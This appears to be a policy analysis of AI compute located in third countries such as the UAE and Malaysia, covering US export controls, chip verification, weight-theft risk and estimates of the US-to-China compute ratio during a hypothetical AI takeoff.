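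The UAE has won concessions from the United States, but its case does not yet show that hosting compute was the reason. It lobbied two administrations for chips, fought alongside the United States against Iran and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy, according to the Hindustan Times. It then received a better export status, before Stargate UAE had opened. Money and military help are enough to explain the better status. The influence of compute will be easier to judge once American companies depend on the site and a dispute arises over something else, such as oil or relations with China.

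A halt in US chip shipments would take months to hurt the UAE, while the Emirati government could cut a data center's power in a day. Washington therefore has the advantage in a long dispute, but the UAE may have it in a short one.

### What inspections and location checks can prove

Conditions on chips are only useful if someone can find out whether owners obey them. An inspector can detect stolen or resold chips fairly cheaply by checking serial numbers. Suppose a company owns 35,000 chips and has secretly sold 5% of them. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

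1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the chance of detecting a missing chip falls to 63%, and inspectors need to sample about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. The method fails if the owner chooses which chips to show or has time to borrow replacements. It also requires a complete list of the chips the company bought. Even if inspectors find that a chip is missing, that doesn't show whether it is in China or in a warehouse, as at Megaspeed.

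A location check can work without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, which is consistent with Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A slow network can only make a chip look farther away than it is. To fake the location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it to answer from a machine near Singapore.

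The check can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected. BIS would have to treat a missing response as a warning sign, which would cause some false alarms when servers are broken or in storage. Published accounts of the American rules for the four countries mention no mandatory check of this kind. The security terms of Humain's license aren't public, so they may include one, and G42 has promised its own cryptographic tracking.

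Neither method detects the rental of computing power. Identifying the user requires contracts, payment records and connection logs, and a front company can make all of these look innocent. BIS will usually get these records more easily from an American cloud company, which it can penalize at home, than from a small Malaysian one.

### Stealing the model instead of the chips

China could also benefit from a foreign site without using its chips, by stealing the weights of a model stored there. A model with 1 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, which can be copied over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. China would then have the result of the whole training run, and it has enough chips of its own to run the model.

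Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that companies should expect model weights to be "significantly harder to adequately secure" if they build abroad. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, criminals and other nonstate groups, and disloyal employees among the threats. Besides copying a model, an intruder might alter it or watch how people use it. The host country's laws may also let its government demand data from companies on its territory, which Brookings notes is true even of close allies.

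Hackers can attack a data center over the internet whether it is in Texas or Abu Dhabi. But its location affects who can enter the building, pressure the staff or serve a court order. Brookings, whose project receives funding from Google's charitable arm, cites no known theft of AI model weights from an overseas site. Its paper lists risks to study but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

Keeping training in the United States would reduce the danger but not remove it, because any site that runs a model needs access to its weights. A developer could serve older models abroad and keep its newest at home, but foreign customers would then get slower or scarcer service. Since BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting weights, that choice rests largely with the companies, which have a commercial interest in using whatever capacity they can get.

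### Policy built on spreading American AI

The Trump administration is seeking influence by promoting AI exports. A 2025 executive order directed the government to promote complete packages of American AI so that the country's technology and standards are "adopted worldwide", CyberScoop reported. The Commerce Department carries out the order through its American AI Exports Program, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program.

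Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the terms for taking part. Companies form a consortium and offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is of US origin. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, so whether a package reaches 51% may depend on how the department values Nvidia's design work. Foreign companies can join unless they are Chinese-owned or based in China. Applicants have a stronger case if they target a country choosing between American and Chinese technology.

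The department had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce agency that runs the program. On November 16, the department named the first 33 consortia, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The consortia also get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. From November 30, companies could also apply for single deals without offering every layer.

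The program doesn't exempt anyone from needing a chip license, and some packages may involve few chip exports. Salesforce, for example, is offering AI agents and data management on its own cloud. Such a sale could tie a customer to American software without adding any computing power in third countries.

The program favors contested markets like Malaysia, but on the day the department named the consortia, BIS announced that chips going there would need licenses. A faster review could help an American package compete with Huawei's offer, but it would not help a Malaysian cloud company buying chips on its own.

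The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica, the State Department's supply chain initiative, in December 2025. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Later members include the UAE, Qatar, India and the Philippines. As of September, Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had not joined, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The declaration doesn't appear to be binding in the way a treaty is.

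Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They plan to set up working groups, including one on AI security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

Membership in Pax Silica hasn't guaranteed access to chips. Singapore signed on a Sunday, and on Monday BIS announced the new license requirement for advanced chips going there, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. India's favorable export status dates from 2018, more than seven years before Pax Silica existed.

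## How much third-country compute would matter in a takeoff

The chips that Chinese companies rent in third countries make up about 3% of world AI compute. American companies operate perhaps three times as much there. But because China has far less compute to begin with, the balance between the two sides would shift more if Chinese companies lost their rented chips than if American companies lost everything they operate in third countries.

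### Counting each side's compute

Suppose a third country has T units of compute. Call the fraction that the American side can use a, the fraction that the Chinese side can use c, and the fraction that neither can use n. Every chip falls into one of these groups, so a + c + n = 1. Then:

American total = compute in the United States + (a × T, added up over all third countries)

Chinese total = compute in China + (c × T, added up over all third countries)

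The fractions correspond to the three positions in the previous section, that this compute strengthens the United States, stays neutral or leaks to China. The neutral fraction n covers chips that a host government keeps for its own ministries and chips that have no electricity to run on.

As an illustration, suppose the United States has 70 units, China has 12 and all other countries have 18.

| What happens to the 18 units | American total | Chinese total | US-to-China ratio |
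|---|---|---|---|
| All serve the United States | 88 | 12 | 7.3 |
| None serves either side | 70 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 12 serve the United States, 6 serve China | 82 | 18 | 4.6 |
| All serve China | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |

In the third case, the United States gets twice as many of the 18 units as China, but the ratio of American to Chinese compute is lower than if neither side got any. This is because one extra unit raises China's 12 by 8.3% but America's 70 by only 1.4%. Starting from a ratio of 5.83, a leak of one unit to China lowers it to 5.38, while a gain of one unit for the United States raises it to 5.92. The number of extra American units needed to offset one leaked unit equals the ratio before the leak, which is 5.83 here.

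The fractions change over time. If ByteDance rents half of a Malaysian site, c is 0.5 until the lease ends, and it could drop to zero the next day. The fractions also depend on what the chips are used for. An American lab might be able to run finished models on nearly all the chips at a group of small sites but be unable to train a large model on any of them.

### The same sum with real estimates

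Epoch AI's customs-based estimate puts the US share of AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72%, China's at about 10%, and the combined share of all other countries, including those in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India, at about 18%.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, nearly twice the 670,000 implied by the older estimates above. The world total would be about 40 million by late 2026 if Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million describes the start of that year and the total has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports for the most recent year it measured. The rented chips would then be about 3% of the total.

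The American part is harder to estimate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operated 56% of those with AI uses, measured by investment. Applying that share to the 18 points gives about 10. But the data stop in 2024 and include planned projects and some in China. The operator isn't always the user, and is not identified for a quarter of the AI investment.

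That leaves about 5 points for neither side.

| Case | American total | Chinese total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 72 + 10 = 82 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 6.3 |
| Chinese rentals end and the chips sit idle | 82 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Chinese rentals end and American companies take the chips | 85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Chinese rentals double | 82 | 16 | 5.1 |
| American companies lose all their capacity in third countries | 72 | 13 | 5.5 |

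Ending the rentals raises the ratio by 1.9, almost regardless of whether an American tenant takes over the chips. A doubling is also plausible. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much compute as they and other Chinese companies already rent. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk.

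The largest uncertainty is how much compute China has at home. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world total at around 5% measured in H100-equivalents, or 11.5% measured in gigawatts, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same power. If China has 5% of the world's compute at home instead of 10%, the best estimate of the ratio rises from 6.3 to 10.3. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power. Smuggled chips may explain part of the disagreement, because not every count includes them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips were smuggled through 2025, which equals about 4% of Stanford HAI's world total.

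Errors in the other numbers matter less. If Chinese rentals were 2 points instead of 3, the ratio would be 6.8, and if they were 4 points, it would be 5.9. It would also be 5.9 if American companies could use only 5 of the 18 points. With these errors combined, the true ratio is probably between 5 and 12.

The sum also counts every chip in the United States toward the American side, which isn't quite right, because the November 2026 rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips there. If they rented one point that way, the ratio would fall to 5.8.

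The swing share, the compute that could change sides, is much smaller than 18 points. Chinese rentals make up about 3 points. The chips that G42 and Humain could buy under their first licenses, India's subsidized pool, Reliance's initial fleet and the first part of Stargate UAE would together add at most about 1.4 points. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would be about 8.6 if all of this went to the American side and about 5.7 if it all went to China. The swing share may be somewhat larger, because this count leaves out small cloud companies whose chips nobody has tallied.

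### Turning compute into time

A ratio is hard to interpret, so it helps to ask how long a side would need to replace what it lost. If a side's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is:

delay in years = ln(compute before ÷ compute after) ÷ ln(2.5)

The American side would fall from 82 to 72 if it lost all its compute in third countries, a delay of about seven weeks. The Chinese side would fall from 13 to 10 if it lost the compute it rents, a delay of nearly three and a half months. China's delay could be longer, because Huawei's output is small and China's compute may not grow as fast as the world's.

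ChinaTalk's own model gives a larger effect. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, each 10% of China's rented compute that the new rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping all of it would cause a delay of more than ten months, and the six months in the article's title correspond to stopping a little under 60%. Differences in enforcement account for about half the spread in the model's results.

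But a delay in compute can lead to a shorter delay in capability. A ratio of 6.3 amounts to two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, while the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers get more out of each chip and can learn from what American labs have already done. They can also train their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation.

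The importance of third-country compute in a takeoff depends heavily on whether Chinese developers could still catch up by learning from the outputs of American models. If American labs kept their best systems for internal research, Chinese developers would have no outputs from them to learn from, and the compute gap would matter more. If someone stole the weights of such a system, the gap would matter less at first, but China would still need chips to run the model. The more useful research extra copies of it could do, the more each rented chip would matter.

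### Training and running models need different chips

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all the compute Chinese companies have, but a third of what those companies can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than chips made in China. Losing the rented chips would raise the ratio of US to Chinese compute by about 25% overall, and by about 50% for compute that can train the most advanced models.

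A takeoff would also depend heavily on inference, because the AI systems doing research have to be run. H100-equivalents understate how good new chips are at inference. *AI chips* puts the yearly growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for peak computing speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research, explains that Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model already has 262,000 tokens of text in memory and processes about 1,000 more. The index therefore reflects memory and the links between chips as well as speed.

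By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s. G42's first allowance of 35,000 GB300-class chips, which equals about 80,000 H100s in peak speed, would run as many agents as 280,000 H200s. When Epoch AI tested the index on Moonshot's Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

New chips in third countries could therefore be more valuable in a takeoff than the tables above imply, to whichever side used them. This is also true of the newest chips in the United States, so the correction increases the importance of who gets Blackwell chips more than the importance of any one place.

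### Stopping the supply

If Washington stopped all chip shipments to third countries, the chips there would keep running while everyone else's compute grew. With 18 units out of 100 fixed and the other 82 growing by a factor of g each year, the share of the 18 units after t years is:

share = 18 ÷ (18 + 82 × g^t)

If the rest of the world's compute tripled in a year while the 18 units stayed constant, the 82 units would become 246, and the share of the 18 would fall to 6.8%. Epoch AI's current growth figure is a little lower than threefold. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. When additions grow steadily, the total ends up growing at the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for g.

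| Time since the cutoff | Share if other compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Share if it triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18% | 18% |
| 3 months | 15% | 14% |
| 6 months | 12% | 11% |
| 1 year | 8% | 7% |
| 2 years | 3.4% | 2.4% |

A cutoff would therefore take effect slowly. After three months, the targeted countries would still have more than four-fifths of their original share. A host government that expected the decisive period to last only that long would have little reason to give in to the threat.

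A cutoff would also be weaker if chip production slowed. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will fall from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the world can't quickly make more of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. At 1.25-fold, the 18 units would still make up about 15% of the total after a full year. If capacity for running AI agents is the right measure instead, and it kept growing 4.6-fold a year, their share would be under 5% after a year. Epoch AI expects that growth to slow, because Nvidia's next system offers a gain of only about 2.2-fold over the GB300.

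The calculation treats third countries as one block, but Washington would be unlikely to cut off Japan and the UAE together. If it cut off a single country with 1% of world compute, that country's share would fall to about 0.4% after a year in which world compute grew 2.5-fold. The withheld chips could go to American data centers if those had enough electricity to run them.

### A takeoff of months and a takeoff of years

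If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips installed when a takeoff began would make up 80% of the total after three months, 63% after six months, 40% after a year and 16% after two years.

In a takeoff lasting a few months, the importance of third-country compute would depend on which chips were already running, who had contracted to use them and who could break those contracts. Most of the Gulf's planned capacity would come too late to matter, since even Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were only due to start by the end of 2026. Johor would matter far more than Abu Dhabi because it already has large clusters running, with Chinese tenants. A well-timed missile strike or power cut could also put a site out of action for the whole takeoff.

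The chips already installed wouldn't decide everything even then, because in six months at the current rate the world would add more than half as much compute as it had at the start. About 78% of new compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026, so these additions would mostly help the American side unless its data centers ran out of power.

If a takeoff lasts several years, most of the chips that will matter in it don't exist yet. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace to have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as when they wrote. Washington would have time to use export licenses to influence where the new chips go, and a country's existing stock would soon be a minor asset.

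The Carnegie Endowment calculates that a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data center one year sooner. That year would be worth even more during a takeoff, so if opposition and grid queues delayed American sites, Gulf and Indian sites that could open on time would be much more attractive than they are now.

Their possible contribution is still limited. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale announcements of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India. It projects around 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2031. If developers built all of the announced capacity, the three countries together would have less than 4% of that total, about the same as the swing share today. In a slow takeoff, these sites would be useful to whoever rented them, but they seem unlikely to decide the outcome.

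### What each side could redirect in a crisis

Washington could most easily redirect third-country compute in data centers that American companies operate. International law lets a government claim authority over its own companies abroad, and Richardson and colleagues argue that the United States could use operators to regulate chips it has already let out of the country. An operator can refuse a tenant immediately, while export controls mostly affect future shipments. In early November 2026, before the rule on renting chips existed, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

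Still, a government can claim authority without having control. The host country also has a claim because the building is on its territory, and Richardson and colleagues note that the result depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

Washington would probably look for more compute at home before it tried any of this. Epoch AI found that the top labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Since 72 of 100 points are in the United States, at least 22 of them would be running something other than frontier labs' work, even if those labs had no chips abroad. That is more than all third countries combined, and no foreign government could withhold it.

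**Seizure by the host.** A host government could send police into an American data center and switch off the chips, but using them would be harder. It would need passwords, software and people who know how the cluster is set up, and the American operator could lock the machines from abroad. A seizure would therefore mostly remove chips from the American side without adding them to the Chinese side. If every third country did this at once, the ratio would fall from 6.3 to 5.5. It would be much worse if a host seized the chips and invited Chinese engineers to run them. If that happened to all 10 American points, the ratio would fall to 3.1. But a large part of those 10 points is probably in Europe, Japan and South Korea, where such a move is hardly imaginable.

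A host country that seized a site would lose its supply of new chips and American spare parts, but like any supply cutoff, this would take months to do harm.

A cloud company needs a legal reason to evict a customer with a long lease, and if it breaks leases, it will struggle to sign new ones. A US government order would be a legal reason under American law, but a Malaysian court might disagree. Some Chinese customers may also have a claim on the hardware. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to an Alibaba company in 2024, so evicting Alibaba could start a fight over who gets the servers.

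The length of the network link rules out some uses of a redirected site. Singapore is about 14,000 kilometers from Los Angeles, so a signal through optical fiber takes at least 140 milliseconds to make the round trip. Bandwidth is a bigger problem. In the simplest form of training, every site has to share its updates to the whole model after each step. For a model with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the updates total 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at 1 terabit per second. An American lab couldn't sensibly add chips in Johor to a training run in Texas this way, though methods that share updates less often would help.

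Running AI agents requires far less data transfer, because a 1,000-token request is only a few kilobytes of text. A lab could copy its model to a foreign site within hours and run thousands of AI researchers or separate experiments there. But it would have to trust the site with its model's weights, and a host government or a damaged undersea cable could cut the connection.

A few third-country sites are large enough for serious training. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and had reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. At that pace, the largest would have around 1.6 million in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates the Nusajaya campus in Johor at 584,000, a bit more than a third of that and nearly twice the June 2025 record. The first part of Stargate UAE would at best match the June 2025 record.

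China's rented compute is vulnerable because it is concentrated at a few sites. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centers in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two are DayOne sites, Nusajaya and Kempas, and the third belongs to Bridge Data Centres. Malaysia could shut down most of this compute by acting against those three sites, much faster than BIS could through licenses. Chinese tenants may also be using overseas compute that nobody has found, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of world AI compute.

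China could also redirect compute that its companies rent under BIS's exemption for recommendation systems. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Sources disagree about how many of the company's servers at DayOne contain AI chips. But if ByteDance switched any advanced chips there to AI research, BIS might not find out for months, which would be too late in a short takeoff.

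### How published scenarios treat third countries

Third-country compute plays little part in the best-known takeoff scenario, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes a race between a leading American company and a Chinese rival, in which China has about 12% of world AI compute, some of it smuggled, and data centers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia are never decisive. In one of the two endings, the US president moves computing power from other American labs to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. That 30-point gain is larger than the 18% of world AI compute now in all third countries combined. If a government could really do this, third-country compute would matter little to the American side.

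*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a story in which an American company automates almost all remote work in early 2026, when the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to slow American AI development under inspection. Inspectors mostly watch the United States, because China has so little compute. Third countries have no role in the story, although they would be an obvious weakness in such an agreement. The American side has 82% of the world's AI computing power, and American companies operate perhaps 10 of those 82 percentage points in third countries. Inspectors who visited only American soil could therefore miss an eighth of the American side's computing power.

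*Europe 2031*, a later scenario, gives third countries their own share of compute and treats it as a source of power, arguing that foreign companies and governments "will think twice" before restricting a continent that owns much of the world's compute. In its alternative ending, Europe's share rises to 15%, and about 9 points of that come from the United States, 1.5 from China and some of the rest from countries like the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But the scenario divides compute by region without tracking who rents the chips, so it would count a ByteDance cluster in Johor as part of the rest of the world's share.

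ChinaTalk's model counts chips rented abroad as Chinese compute. It estimates when China's compute reaches a given level but doesn't cover what AI systems do with that compute, so it isn't a takeoff model.

One reason scenarios leave out third countries is that hardly any developers based there train frontier models. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data shows that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train them. The chart sorts models by the developer's country rather than where the chips were, so Kimi K3 would count as Chinese, although the White House says Moonshot trained it in Thailand.

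If a scenario leaves out third countries and counts only the compute inside the United States and China, the US-to-China ratio is 7.2, compared with the best estimate of 6.3. That error is well within the uncertainty about China's own chips. The omission is much more serious for a scenario about whether a Chinese lab can train a frontier model during a takeoff, because it removes a third of the compute China could use.
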